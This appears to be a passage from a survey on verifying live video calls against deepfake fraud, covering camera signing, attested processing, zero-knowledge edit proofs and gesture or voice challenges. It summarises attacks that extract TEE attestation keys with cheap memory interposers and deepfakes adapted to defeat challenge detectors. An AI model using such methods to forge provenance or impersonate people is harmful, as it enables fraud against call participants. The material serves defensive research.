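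In the table, going from 30 to 60 frames a second adds 8 kilobits a second in both columns, almost exactly the size of 30 extra 32-byte hashes. The hashes therefore account for about 8 of the 27 kilobits at 30 frames a second. The other 19 come from a fixed overhead of roughly 2,400 bytes per group, so they halve when the groups are twice as long. ONVIF reduces this overhead by letting cameras send their certificates once in a separate message. It also offers a low-bitrate mode without the list of hashes, but then a single missing frame makes the whole group fail verification.

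Longer groups of frames need less signature data but delay verification. ONVIF recommends an extra signature partway through any group longer than five seconds. Secure hardware also takes time to sign, so the camera may insert the signature several frames late instead of holding up the video. Axis advises developers to buffer the video if they want to show only verified frames, and to expect the last frames to be unsigned if a recording stops early.

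An adversary on the network can't change a signed frame without detection but, as ONVIF acknowledges, can remove every signing message. The video will still play, because players ignore those messages when displaying it. A player should then report the video as "not signed", but a guard who doesn't know that the camera is supposed to sign could assume that it doesn't. This is a realistic concern with Axis cameras, because signing is off by default. ONVIF also leaves some configuration data and other SEI messages out of the hashes, and acknowledges that these can still affect how the video looks.

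### Which devices sign live video

Professional cameras and phones mostly sign files. Sony (2025) launched video signing for news organisations on five cameras in October 2025, and the list had grown to nine by March 2026 (Photo Rumors, *Sony announced the expansion of its Camera Authenticity Solution*, 2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* for individual photographers covered only still images as of December 2026. Canon (2026) has introduced a signing system for news organisations and charges to activate it. The Pixel 10 adds credentials to every JPEG photo (Security Affairs, *Google Pixel 10 adds C2PA to camera and Photos*). Apple's Reference Image mode, also for photographs, works on the iPhone 18 Pro models (MacRumors, *Apple Details How Reference Image Proves a Photo is Real*, 2026).

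| Device or system | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Axis cameras with the company's Edge Vault security hardware | Live video, if the owner switches signing on |
| Cameras that follow ONVIF's add-on | Live video, once manufacturers adopt the final version |
| Sony's supported professional cameras | Video files and still images |
| Google Pixel 10 | JPEG photos |
| iPhone 18 Pro | Photos taken in Apple's special mode |

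The September trial by Sony and Reuters came closest to live video among the professional systems. According to Sony (2026), the camera records C2PA information as it films, and the system transfers pieces of the file almost immediately. Reuters can start editing before filming has finished, but it receives file segments, not a signed live feed. If another tool strips out the C2PA information, Reuters can recover it using a watermark in the picture.

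A video call needs a signature on the live webcam feed, which these file-based systems don't provide. The security-camera method could in principle sign the video but not the audio, so the clerk who heard "Pay the Lisbon supplier" would still have no signature for those words.

### When a camera signs the wrong image

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, saying the release would help protect people and businesses from falsified images. Eight days later, it confirmed that a flaw involving multiple exposures could lead the camera to sign an image it should not have. Nikon suspended the service and, later in September, emailed registered users. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, which reproduces the email, reports that the company would revoke all the certificates it had issued.

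Revocation affected honest photographers too. A checker can't tell from a certificate which pictures exploited the flaw, so Nikon had to revoke the certificates behind all of them. The tools that check C2PA signatures also had to change, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Revoking a certificate has no effect on a tool that doesn't check for revocation or handle it correctly.

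The camera signed data it should have rejected, so stronger protection for the key would not have prevented this failure. Phones have the same weakness. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) reports that a compromised Android phone can sign files that did not come from its camera sensor, even though the phone's camera app has C2PA's highest security rating. A valid camera signature is therefore evidence that a file came from the camera only if the software that sends data to the signing chip is also intact.

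### Filming a screen

Even a perfectly secure camera can produce a misleading signature if someone points it at a screen. The signature is genuine because the camera did record what was in front of it. Vilesov, Tian and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Solutions to Deepfakes* by photographing an AI-generated picture with a signing app, and the photo passed verification.

An image may show signs that the camera was pointed at a screen. One common sign is moiré, a pattern of false stripes that appears when the grids of the screen and the sensor overlap. Vilesov and colleagues consider detection from a single image difficult and prefer to measure whether the scene has depth. When a hand-held camera shakes slightly, near objects shift more than distant ones, whereas everything on a flat screen moves together. A webcam fixed to a monitor doesn't shake, so this test would help less in a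 meeting. Two lenses can measure depth without movement, but Vilesov and colleagues warn that a display showing each lens a different view could defeat this method.

The researchers expect better results from properties of light that a display can't easily reproduce. A lidar sensor measures distance with laser light, and other sensors can detect polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Each extra sensor makes the camera more expensive. They compare these options in theory and don't report error rates.

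Sony already sells a version of the depth check and says that a signature alone "cannot confirm authenticity". Supported cameras capture the picture and depth data along the same line of sight, and Sony's verification site reports whether the subject was three-dimensional. Sony calls the check highly accurate for video but gives no error rates in its announcement. The PXW-Z300, which Sony describes as the first camcorder to record C2PA data directly into video files, doesn't support the depth check.

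Flatness isn't proof of fraud either, since a reporter may have good reason to film a painting, a document or a screen. Vilesov and colleagues suggest labelling each picture as mainly flat or three-dimensional and letting viewers decide whether that fits the claim. A clerk should be suspicious if the finance director's face is labelled "flat", but a "three-dimensional" label would not rule out an impersonator sitting in front of the camera. Sony similarly cautions that its reports verify how a photo was made, not whether its caption is true.

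### Who signs after the camera

A camera's signature remains valid only while the compressed data stay the same. According to ONVIF, software can copy, store, transport or repackage signed video without invalidating the signature, provided it keeps the signing messages. Transcoding, such as converting a stream from H.264 to H.265 or lowering its bitrate, breaks the signature because it compresses the pictures again.

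An AI layer on a meeting server has the same effect when it relights the director's face. The server can't sign the altered video as the camera, because the key is locked inside the camera. Like a dubbing service under C2PA, it has to check the camera's signature on the incoming video and sign its own output.

In many calls, software on the director's laptop would do this before the server does. If it blurs the background, it breaks the webcam's signature, so it has to sign the altered video before sending it. The server then checks the laptop's signature and replaces it with its own. The clerk's device may sharpen the picture after checking the server's signature, and nobody signs that last change.

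IPTC has published a recorded example of such a chain. A C2PA-enabled Sony camera filmed a report on a conference in Toronto. Editors working in Adobe Premiere added a clip that Firefly, Adobe's image and video generator, had made and signed. Premiere signed the edited version, and CBC/Radio-Canada then signed the finished video as its publisher. A viewer can follow the whole history, but only after the browser has loaded the complete video, so this format would not work for a live call.

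If the server relights the picture during a call, the camera's signature no longer matches the pixels on the clerk's screen, so the clerk can't use it to check whether the server changed only the lighting. That check would require evidence about the processing itself, such as an attestation from a protected processor identifying the program it ran.

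## Attested processing and proofs of permitted edits

When a meeting server signs video that it has relit, the clerk still has to trust the operator's account of what the software did. With attestation, the clerk can rely on a statement generated by the processor instead. Zero-knowledge proofs let the clerk check the edit mathematically without trusting the processor, but they take much longer.

### How a processor vouches for a program

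A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to protect the code and data inside it from the machine's operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that with a TEE, a cloud company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. The operator can still switch the machine off, but shouldn't be able to read the protected memory or change the program while it runs.

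Attestation begins when the processor *measures* a program, which means hashing its code and settings as it loads them. A verifier then sends a fresh random value, as in challenge-response. The hardware uses a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for to sign a report containing the measurement and the random value. The verifier checks the signature and the random value, and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs. The random value stops an operator from presenting an old report while running something else.

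The attestation report describes a program, so it must still be linked to the video. To do this, the program generates a new key pair inside the TEE and has the hardware include the public key, or its hash, in the report. The private key stays inside the TEE, so anything signed with it came from the measured program. The verifier can check the report once at the start and then check only ordinary signatures.

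### Vronicle's chain of filters

*Vronicle* (Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2021) applies these steps to edited video. The system records on an Android phone, edits on a cloud server, and lets the viewer check both the camera and every edit. The server uses Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), whose protected areas are called *enclaves*.

Phone makers tightly restrict which programs can run in a phone's TEE, so the prototype relied on SafetyNet, a Google service that reported whether a phone's system and app were intact. For each recording, the app made a new key pair and used the hash of the public key in place of a verifier's random value. It requested one report before filming and another afterwards, because a single report at the start would not reveal whether someone took over the phone during filming. The app then signed the video and erased the private key.

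On the server, a decoder turns the compressed video into frames, filters change the frames, and an encoder compresses them again. The prototype has six filters: blur, sharpen, brightness, greyscale, noise removal and white balance. The decoder, the encoder and each filter run in separate enclaves. A single enclave for everything would have been faster, but its measurement would change with every choice and order of filters. Six filters, each used at most once, allow 1,956 sequences, and a viewer would need an approved measurement for each one, instead of the eight needed with separate enclaves.

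Suppose a video passes through noise removal and then brightening. The decoder checks the phone's signature and signs each frame. The noise filter checks the decoder's signature, cleans the frame, adds its own measurement to the record and signs the result. The brightness filter does the same with the cleaned frame. The encoder checks that every frame has arrived, puts the frames in order and signs the finished video.

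The viewer never receives the original frames and so can't check the phone's signature on them. Instead, the viewer relies on the measurements, which show that each enclave ran a program that checks the signatures on its input. The server therefore doesn't have to send every intermediate version of the video.

The record is small. Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Vronicle*, the conference version of the work, that it takes up 11,194 bytes for ten seconds of 1080p video with three filters. SafetyNet's reports account for 10,810 of those bytes. The record includes the frame rate, so it would expose an edit like the one in a 2019 video of the US politician Nancy Pelosi, which someone had slowed down to make her seem to struggle with her words.

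A viewer can tell which filters ran, but not whether the person who filmed the video asked for them. A server could therefore blur a document that the director was holding up in a meeting, and the record would still be valid as long as the blur filter was approved. The record also lists each filter's settings, but the prototype checks only the filter's identity. Liu and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could rate videos for viewers, much as credit agencies rate investments, but they leave the method for later work.

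### Vronicle's speed and the hardware that replaced it

The researchers tested the system with a Samsung Galaxy S20+ phone and an eight-core server in Microsoft's cloud. All the clips were 720p.

| Test | Time |
|---|---|
| Two-second clip, fastest single filter | 7.3 seconds |
| Two-second clip with sharpening, white balance and noise removal | 13.1 seconds |
| Ten-second clip, all six filters | about 44 seconds |
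| Uploading the ten-second clip to YouTube, for comparison | 31 seconds on average |
| Viewer's check of the record | 3.4 seconds |

Vronicle took 44 seconds for a ten-second clip, or 4.4 seconds for each second of video. Liu and colleagues conclude that this is fast enough for videos that people watch later, but not for video conferencing.

The protection accounts for only part of the delay, since even the unprotected programs couldn't keep up with live video. With two filters, enclaves took 44 per cent longer than ordinary programs doing the same work; with six, they took 63 per cent longer. Giving each filter its own enclave added 14 per cent with two filters but 119 per cent with six, because fast filters sat idle while slow ones finished. To speed up processing, the researchers proposed handling several frames at once and moving the filters to graphics processors (GPUs), but no GPU with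 a TEE was on sale at the time.

Manufacturers have since changed most of this hardware. Intel discontinued SGX for consumer computers, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). Google has replaced SafetyNet with Play Integrity. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift on servers from enclaves to *confidential virtual machines*, in which the TEE protects an entire virtual computer, including its operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia offers similar protection for the GPUs that run AI models.

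The new designs suit AI much better. Intel's change to memory encryption aimed to raise the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, enough for very large models, but it gave up some of the older design's safeguards against memory tampering. The measurement of a virtual machine also covers far more code than that of a blur filter, so it is harder to inspect everything the hash covers.

### Attesting an AI service

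Vronicle changes the picture but leaves the sound unchanged, so its tests don't cover translation. Dstack, a toolkit from the Phala Network for running server programs inside Intel's confidential virtual machines, is a published design closer to an AI meeting service. Chuang and colleagues examined two dstack applications, including a front end for a large language model that used Nvidia's attestation as evidence that the GPU was protected.

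A translation server built on this pattern would follow the same steps as Vronicle's filters. The measurement would have to cover both the code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because the same code translates differently with different weights. At the start of the meeting, the clerk's software would send a random value, check the signed report and look up the measurement. The server would then check the signature on the director's German audio and sign each piece of English audio together with a hash of the German audio it came from.

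The clerk would then have evidence that this code and this model processed this input and produced this output. An ordinary signed edit history contains only the service's own statement that this happened. The clerk would also have this evidence for generated translations, which nobody can reliably reproduce.

Someone has to decide which measurements to approve. Companies replace their models often, as Google has done in Meet, and each new model would need a new entry on every verifier's list. A reviewer can learn what a blur filter does by reading its code, but can't tell from a model's billions of weights how it will translate a particular sentence. Approval might therefore mean little more than that the company had published the hash. That would still be useful, because an operator couldn't run a special version for one meeting without changing the measurement.

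Attestation can't establish that the output is faithful. If an approved model drops the director's "nicht", the clerk hears an instruction to pay even though the measurement is correct. Approving models based on their test results would make such errors less likely, but the hardware can't detect them when they occur. An attested server will also translate a deepfake voice unless it rejects audio that lacks a signature from a trusted source.

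### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Liu and colleagues assumed that nobody would physically attack the processor. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that cast doubt on this assumption. Each requires physical access to the server to attach a device to its memory.

| Attack | Memory affected | Cost of the device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | $50 | Read memory protected by SGX and broke AMD's attestation on fully patched machines |
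| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in newer servers | under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel key that allows forged SGX and TDX reports, and extracted signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

For a verifier, the theft of an attestation key is the most serious result. Whoever holds the key can sign a report for any program, and the verifier can't distinguish that report from a genuine one. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the key came from a machine in fully trusted status, so refusing machines with outdated software would not have helped. The TEE.fail researchers also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running the work without any protection, and did so with applications including the language-model front end on dstack.

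Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, which made the threat seem remote. The researchers also believe that brief access to the machine is enough, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*. They say rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians and law enforcement might have this access, as might anyone who can tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

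The chip makers replied that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack affects its newer Xeon processors, but still treats physical attacks as out of scope. AMD takes the same position on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and plans no mitigations for either. Intel also told SecurityWeek that a memory encryption feature on some Xeon processors can add protection, and it urged customers to secure their machines physically.

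This is a reasonable answer for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts and mainly fears hackers. It is much less helpful to a clerk who wants protection from the company running the translation server, because that company, or the cloud provider it rents from, has physical access to it. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* notes that these technologies are supposed to protect data even from malicious insiders. Chuang and colleagues find that many applications use server TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator, even though the TEEs rely on the operator for physical security.

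A software update can't fix the underlying weakness, which lies in how the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for robust hardware fixes "not realistic as of 2026" and proposes that organisations endorse machines instead. Several blockchain projects are introducing checks that a server is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. These measures require users to trust an organisation again, and they help most when that organisation is independent of the one running the meeting.

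Physical security doesn't stop every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. A verifier therefore has to consider the processor's model as well as its location.

### Proving an edit without trusting the server

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For edited video, the statement is that a signed original exists and that applying certain edits to it produces the published version. The viewer doesn't need to see the original, so a news channel can crop an informant out of the picture and still prove where the rest came from.

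*VerITAS*, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, uses such proofs to show that a signed photo has undergone only certain edits. Video is harder because it contains far more data and its compression discards detail. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe *Eva* as the first cryptographic protocol to handle both problems.

With Eva, the camera hashes the original footage and signs the hash. An editor changes the footage, compresses it, and computes a proof that the signature is valid and that the compressed video was made from the signed footage with only those changes and that compression. The viewer receives only the compressed video and the proof. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an editor who changed anything else would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

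H.264 compression divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so the proof has to cover 3,600 blocks for each 720p frame, or 108,000 for each second of video at 30 frames a second. Eva handles a few blocks at a time and folds each result into a running proof. Memory use therefore stays at about 10 gigabytes however long the video is, although a final compression step needs 50 to 60 gigabytes. Eva also avoids proving the most complicated parts of the encoding, because the viewer's software can recover the relevant data from the compressed video.

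The finished proof is 448 bytes, about a twenty-fifth the size of Vronicle's record for a ten-second clip. More importantly, it doesn't depend on a secret inside the server, so opening the machine doesn't help an operator forge one. The camera's key and software still have to be trustworthy, because a proof built on a false original would also pass verification.

People also have to decide which edits to permit. Most newsrooms would accept cropping, but a crop can change the meaning of a reply by removing the person the speaker is answering, even when the proof correctly shows that the editor only cropped the picture.

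### Proving time compared with real time

The first version of Eva took about 2.5 hours to prove one minute of 720p video on a consumer desktop computer. The version presented at a conference in 2025 took about 2.4 hours for two minutes of video. That is about 72 seconds of proving per second of video, while a live channel needs one second or less.

Zhang and colleagues also compare Eva with systems for photographs, including VerITAS and VIMz, by proving time per pixel. Multiplying those times by the 921,600 pixels in a 720p frame gives a rough proving time per frame for each system. The figures for the photo systems are only estimates because the researchers measured those systems on much larger images.

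| System | Proving time for one 720p frame |
|---|---|
| VIMz | about 154 seconds |
| VerITAS | about 88 seconds |
| Eva, first version | about 5 seconds |
| Eva, 2025 version | about 2.4 seconds |
| Needed for live video at 30 frames a second | 0.033 seconds |

Using more computers would not remove the delay. If 72 machines took turns with two-second segments, they could together keep pace with a stream, but each segment would still take one machine 144 seconds. The clerk would have to wait more than two minutes after hearing the instruction to learn whether the picture was a permitted edit. That delay would be acceptable for a recorded news clip or for payments that a company always holds for a few minutes, but it is far too long for a conversation.

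Newer systems extend what such proofs can cover. *zk-Cinema* (Frolov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) expresses common video edits as matrix multiplications, which suit the proof system, and stores video in a format that reduces the work. The paper describes its performance as competitive with earlier systems, which suggests a gain considerably smaller than the 72-fold increase over Eva's 2025 speed needed to reach real time.

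*Two-Level IVC* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proving the work of an AI layer. Its system covers greyscale conversion, cropping and two kinds of neural network, and it links the proof to a camera's C2PA credentials without requiring a TEE for the processing. Unlike Eva, it is not tied to H.264. However, the non-linear steps in neural networks greatly increase the number of calculations to prove. The paper's networks are also designed to analyse video, which is a smaller task than generating a translated voice. A proof for a translation model would have the same limit as attestation, because a model can run correctly and still mistranslate.

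## Gesture and voice challenges during a call

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can show what happened to a picture after it entered the channel, but not whether the face was false from the start. An ordinary webcam feed carries no signature that could show this either. A clerk who is suspicious can ask the caller to do something awkward, such as turning sideways with a hand over the mouth, and watch what happens to the face.

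### Why an awkward request can expose a fake

In *DF-Captcha* (2022), Yisroel Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University proposed using such requests against fraudulent calls. The name comes from the CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell people from bots, usually by testing whether software can recognise something such as distorted letters. A challenge on a call instead tests whether deepfake software can produce something outside its training. Mirsky argued that this favours the defender, because inventing a new challenge is easier than improving a deepfake model.

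A typical face-swap program finds the face in each frame, generates the target's face in the same pose and blends it into the impostor's head. It works best on faces like those in its training pictures, which are often frontal and unobstructed. In *GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022), a hand in front of a swapped face sometimes vanished behind it, and the software failed to copy the dent made by a finger pressed into a cheek. Similarly, voice converters, which make one person's speech sound like another's, are trained mainly on normal speech, so whispering or talking over music can distort the result.

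The clerk, or software acting for the clerk, has to check both that the caller performed the task and that the result looks or sounds real, because a program that leaves out the hand may still produce a convincing face. As in any challenge-response test, the request also has to be unpredictable. A recorded conference like the one Hong Kong police described would fail almost any such request, but a real-time deepfake can at least respond.

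### Early tests on faces

GOTCHA recorded 47 people performing eight tasks, including turning the head, covering the face with a hand and sticking out the tongue. Three deepfake programs then swapped the participants' faces with one another's, producing about 55,800 fake videos. Forty-three judges watched a selection of genuine and fake clips and reached an AUC of 0.886. The researchers' own software reached 0.801, while two established deepfake detectors scored 0.500 and 0.537 on similar videos, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

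Covering the face worked best. By the software's measure, only 6 to 11 per cent of the fakes reproduced the hand movement properly. Turning the head was much less revealing, because the programs usually copied that movement.

The automated result is harder to apply to a real call than the human result. The software measured how far each fake fell short of a genuine recording of the target doing the same task, and a clerk is unlikely to have a genuine video of, for example, the finance director holding a hand over their face.

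Mittal and colleagues asked participants which tasks they would willingly do in an online meeting, and the most acceptable tasks weren't the ones that exposed fakes best. A junior employee may also hesitate to ask a senior colleague to poke their own cheek, particularly when the caller says a payment is urgent.

### Early tests on voices

Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, applied the idea to telephone calls. Their system, D-CAPTCHA, gives the caller a random task, such as humming a particular tune, and makes four checks:

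- *Realism:* does the response sound like a human recording?
- *Identity:* does the voice match the one the caller used just before the task?
- *Task:* did the caller do what the system asked?
- *Time:* did the response begin within about a second?

The identity check catches a caller who switches off the voice converter to perform the task. It compares the caller's voice only with an earlier sample from the same call, so it doesn't show whose voice it is. The person receiving the call still has to recognise the voice.

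The researchers recorded 20 volunteers performing nine tasks and converted the recordings into other people's voices. With every check except the time limit, the system was 91 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the task, while the best detector without challenges was 71 per cent accurate. For both results, the researchers tuned each detector to reject about 1 per cent of genuine samples.

Much of that improvement seems to come from combining the checks. A challenge can disrupt the deepfake, but it can also make a detector less accurate. The best realism detector had an AUC of 0.949 on ordinary speech and between 0.833 and 0.978 across the tasks. Another detector fell from 0.952 on ordinary speech to 0.538 when people clapped while talking.

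A year later, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues found in *PITCH* (2024) that a newer voice converter had made six of the nine tasks ineffective. They recorded 100 speakers performing 20 tasks and generated 1.6 million fakes. Ten of the 20 tasks remained useful, including whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth and speaking over music. With these ten, software detected fakes with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.560 for ordinary speech.

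The researchers then asked 91 listeners to judge a smaller, harder set of recordings, half of them fake. Each listener gave an answer, saw the software's verdict and could then change the answer. The researchers also calculated how accurate the decisions would have been if the software had overruled listeners whenever it was more confident than they were. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for some of the tasks.

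| What the speaker did | Listeners alone | Listeners shown the software's verdict | Software able to overrule listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke normally | 52.2 | 66.7 | 88.4 |
| Used foreign words | 58.5 | 71.3 | 85.4 |
| Whispered | 69.6 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Spoke in a high voice | 84.5 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| Cupped a hand over the mouth | 84.9 | 91.2 | 93.9 |
| Spoke over instrumental music | 89.2 | 94.6 | 95.1 |

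Across ordinary speech and all ten tasks, listeners were right 72.6 per cent of the time alone and 79.4 per cent after seeing the software's verdict. Accuracy rose to 84.5 per cent when the software could overrule them, but the software alone scored 87.7 per cent. The reason to keep a person involved is therefore control over the decision, not accuracy. Listeners who were wrong accepted a correct verdict 45.4 per cent of the time, and listeners who were right accepted a wrong verdict 29.8 per cent of the time.

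The result for normal speech in the last column is puzzling because the software alone could barely separate real from fake normal speech in the full collection, yet listeners using it reached 88.4 per cent accuracy, higher than for whispering. The smaller set contained only selected, high-quality recordings, which may explain the difference. Either way, the joint figure of 84.5 per cent is weaker evidence for the challenges than the listeners' unaided accuracy, which rose from near guessing to almost 90 per cent for the best tasks.

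Genuine speakers didn't always perform the tasks recognisably either. Human checkers accepted only 43 per cent of genuine attempts to speak while holding the nose, which is one reason the researchers dropped that task. They also hadn't tested PITCH against commercial voice generators, which criminals can also use.

People have since become more likely to mistake real speech for fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026) compared 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people with results from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech hardly changed, going from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. These listeners heard recordings without challenges, so the study doesn't show whether a challenge would restore their confidence.

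### The Brno study of live face swaps

GOTCHA used fakes made from recordings, whereas the October 2026 study at Brno University of Technology ran the face swap live while software issued the instructions. Its 108 sessions with six volunteers used two face-swap tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion, to impersonate 24 identities. Firc and colleagues matched each identity to the volunteer by gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch would have made the fakes easier to spot.

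Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by five to nine actions in random order. The actions fell into four groups: moving the head, changing expression, covering part of the face, and doing two things at once, such as turning left with a hand over the mouth. A detector not trained on either tool scored the frames. The table shows its AUC for each type of action.

| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
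|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Moving the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

The rise from 0.878 to 0.988 mentioned earlier is for whole sessions, with the scores from all the actions averaged. The 0.988 is higher than any figure in the table because averaging several measurements cancels out some of their errors. The result didn't depend on any one volunteer, since the AUC stayed between 0.983 and 0.998 when the researchers left out each person in turn.

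Averaging also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the gestures. The detector typically had six actions to average but only one two-second stretch of sitting still. If six independent stretches of sitting still each gave an AUC of 0.878, and the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, averaging them would raise the AUC to about 0.998 without any gestures. Successive pictures of the same face aren't independent, so the real gain from extra footage would be smaller. Because the study didn't test a longer period of sitting still, it supports the whole procedure more strongly than the claim that movement itself exposes the fake.

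### When covering the face helps the fake

Against FaceFusion, covering the face gave a lower AUC (0.840) than sitting still (0.910), whereas in GOTCHA it was the best challenge. The likely explanation is an optional FaceFusion feature that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them out of the swap. The viewer then sees the impostor's real hand, without the blurring or disappearing that gave older fakes away. The hand also hides part of the false face, which may leave the detector less to inspect.

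Firc and colleagues can't confirm this explanation because they ran no FaceFusion sessions without the feature. The drop could also be partly due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.180 to a fall of 0.017, which excludes zero, but the study made eight such comparisons. If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero about a third of the time.

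The other seven differences could be due to chance, so the table doesn't establish a general ranking of gestures. A company that chose its challenges from the 2022 results could now be relying on a test that favours the attacker. It would need to repeat the tests as face-swap tools change.

The study's conditions also limit how far its results apply. All six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group. They sat 50 to 70 centimetres from the camera in diffuse daylight, and the video ran at a fixed 1280 by 720 pixels and 30 frames a second. In practice, a clerk may have to judge a director who is calling from a dark hotel room over a poor connection.

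### Response time as evidence

A real-time deepfake has to generate each frame before sending it, which takes time. In the Brno sessions, the software measured the time from the end of one action to its confirmation of the next. The median was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion and 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive. Attack sessions were slower for all six volunteers, by 0.2 to 1.6 seconds.

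Average response time alone separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732. At that level, about 695 of the 2,592 pairs of one attack and one genuine session would be ranked in the wrong order. This is too weak to justify rejecting a caller, but it can add to evidence from the picture. Timing was most useful when people covered their faces, the task that gave the weakest visual evidence against FaceFusion. Its AUC there was 0.800 for single actions.

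Generating the face accounts for only part of the delay. The attack video also passed through a virtual camera, which the genuine video didn't, and the software may have needed longer to recognise some gestures in the face-swapped video. An honest caller might also be slower if they use a virtual camera to blur the background, have a slow connection, or hear the instruction through a translator. The researchers recommend calibrating the timing for each system.

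D-CAPTCHA's one-second limit is meant to leave a fraudster too little time to switch to slower, better software. The limit has become less useful as voice conversion has sped up. In *D-CAPTCHA++* (Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a newer converter could produce a sample within the limit.

### What a failed challenge means

At the Brno error rates given earlier (2.8 per cent of attacks missed, 11.1 per cent of genuine sessions rejected), an attack is 8.75 times as likely as a genuine session to trigger an alarm. If one call in 1,000 is an attack, the illustrative rate used earlier, an alarm raises the chance that the call is an attack from 0.1 per cent to only about 0.9 per cent.

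A passed challenge changes the odds of an attack more. Genuine sessions passed 32 times as often as attacks, so a pass reduces the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32,000. If one call in ten is an attack, perhaps because the company tests only unexpected requests for money, the chance after a pass is still about 1 in 290, which may be too high for a payment of 40,000 euros.

If one call in 1,000 is an attack, and a system catches every attack but also rejects 1 per cent of genuine callers, only about one alarm in 11 will be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the system could reject only about one genuine caller in 1,000. A study with 36 genuine sessions can't show whether a system is that accurate.

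D-CAPTCHA's design drops the call if any check fails, which would disconnect one honest caller in nine at the Brno error rates. Calling the director back on a known number after a failed check would inconvenience an honest caller much less and expose most impostors. A listener's suspicion is even weaker evidence than a failed check. At the error rates Müller found for ordinary speech, it only doubles the odds that the voice is fake.

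### Tests against adapted attackers

Challenges aren't secret, so a fair test has to include attackers who have prepared for them. GOTCHA tested an improved version of one face-swap program and found that it resisted the challenges much better, especially those that covered the face. In response, it used a sequence of four challenges. By the end, both human judges and software gave the fakes an average score close to 90 on a scale where 100 is the worst quality. The published scores for the sequence cover only the fakes, so they don't show how many honest callers would fail at least one of the four tasks.

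Nguyen-Le and colleagues tested adapted attacks on a rebuilt version of D-CAPTCHA. The attacks succeeded 32.3 per cent of the time against its realism detectors and 31.3 per cent of the time against its task checks. After the researchers retrained the system on altered samples, the rates fell to 2.3 and 0.6 per cent.

Those results are limited evidence of a threat to real calls. The researchers didn't send the attacks over a telephone network, where compression might have made them fail, and couldn't guarantee that the attacks would pass the identity check. The improvement after retraining shows resistance only to the attacks in the study, and a later attacker may use different ones.

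Mittal and colleagues argue in PITCH that there will always be some sound a deepfake can't produce faithfully, because the models don't simulate the human vocal tract. The history of these tests gives less reason for confidence. A model trained on enough recordings of whispering doesn't need to simulate a throat to imitate a whisper. Defenders may always be able to find another task, but it has to be one that an honest finance director can and will perform during a business call.

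### Beauty filters, noise removal and false alarms

Honest callers also change their faces with filters. *Deceptive Beauty* (Concas, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) applied a skin-smoothing filter to genuine and fake faces, then tested two detectors on them, based on the image-recognition networks AlexNet and VGG19. The table shows the detectors' error rates in per cent, with their thresholds unchanged.

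| Smoothing | AlexNet: genuine faces flagged | AlexNet: fakes missed | VGG19: genuine faces flagged | VGG19: fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 30.1 |
| Lightest tested | 30.4 | 14.3 | 23.0 | 42.7 |
| Heaviest tested | 57.0 | 8.0 | 25.0 | 48.4 |

The same smoothing filter made one detector more likely to flag honest people as fake and the other more likely to accept fakes. A company can't correct for this by moving the threshold in one direction for everyone, because the right adjustment depends on the detector and on whether the caller is using a filter. Both detectors performed poorly even without the filter, so the figures may not apply to better ones.

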